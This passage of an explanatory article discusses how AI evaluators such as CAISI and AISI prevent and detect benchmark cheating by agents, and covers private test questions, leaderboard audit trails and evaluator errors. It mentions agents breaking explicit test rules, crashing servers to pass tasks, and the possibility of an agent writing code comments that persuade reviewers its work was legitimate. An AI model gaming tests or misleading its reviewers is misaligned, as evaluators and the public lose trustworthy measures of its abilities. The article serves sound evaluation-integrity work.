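An agent could write a comment in its code that persuades the reviewers its work was legitimate. CAISI doesn't report testing this. Using three different reviewers and having people check the results gives some protection, but people checked only the cases the reviewers flagged.

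Preventing cheating is usually safer than detecting it, but it can change what the test measures. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. For cybersecurity tasks, it lets models install software and visit approved websites, because real security researchers consult documentation and CAISI wants to know how well a model would do in practice. Scale AI, which also evaluates models, found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks and their answers are available.

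CAISI also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench instructions forbade models to look up additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the source code. They didn't forbid crashing the server without using the intended vulnerability. The new instructions allow the download and state that such a crash counts as a failure. Clear rules make comparisons fairer, since otherwise a model that respects the evaluator's intention can score lower than one that doesn't. The new instructions also reduced false alarms from the transcript reviewers. But the models in AISI's tests broke explicit rules, so evaluators still have to check for violations.

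### Private questions, audit trails and outside evaluators

An agent can't look up the answers to private test questions online, but the questions are hard to keep private. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. After the first run, whether they stay private depends on the developer's promise not to keep or use them.

Sometimes the developer has the benchmark questions from the start. ZDNet Korea, in an article produced with the help of language models, reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and had access to them and their answers, except for a held-out set. The article calls this cheating, but access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Still, only the held-out set could provide a properly independent score.

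Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and did not say what the benchmark contains or how it was checked.

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail. It would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose and what the evaluator did about leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a separate score for that part. After auditing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, but according to Ganhotra it didn't publish which tasks were broken. Other people therefore can't exclude those tasks and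 recalculate existing scores.

An audit trail of this kind describes the benchmark more than the entries. It would have helped readers judge a SWE-bench score, but it wouldn't have revealed that Meta had tested 27 variants on Arena. Arena would have to publish how many variants each company had tested. Even then, a company could privately run many variants on a public benchmark and report only the best, and no leaderboard would have a record of the others.

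Independent evaluators have less reason to choose a flattering result, but the developer can still limit what they see. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its study of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to those models' reasoning. AISI also warns that pressure to publish quickly may leave evaluators too little time to check for cheating.

Outside evaluators make mistakes too. CAISI discovered that it had accidentally left the answer to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file that agents could read. It had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so the scores weren't strictly comparable. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify whether agents should have internet access, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading transcripts published by the other evaluators.
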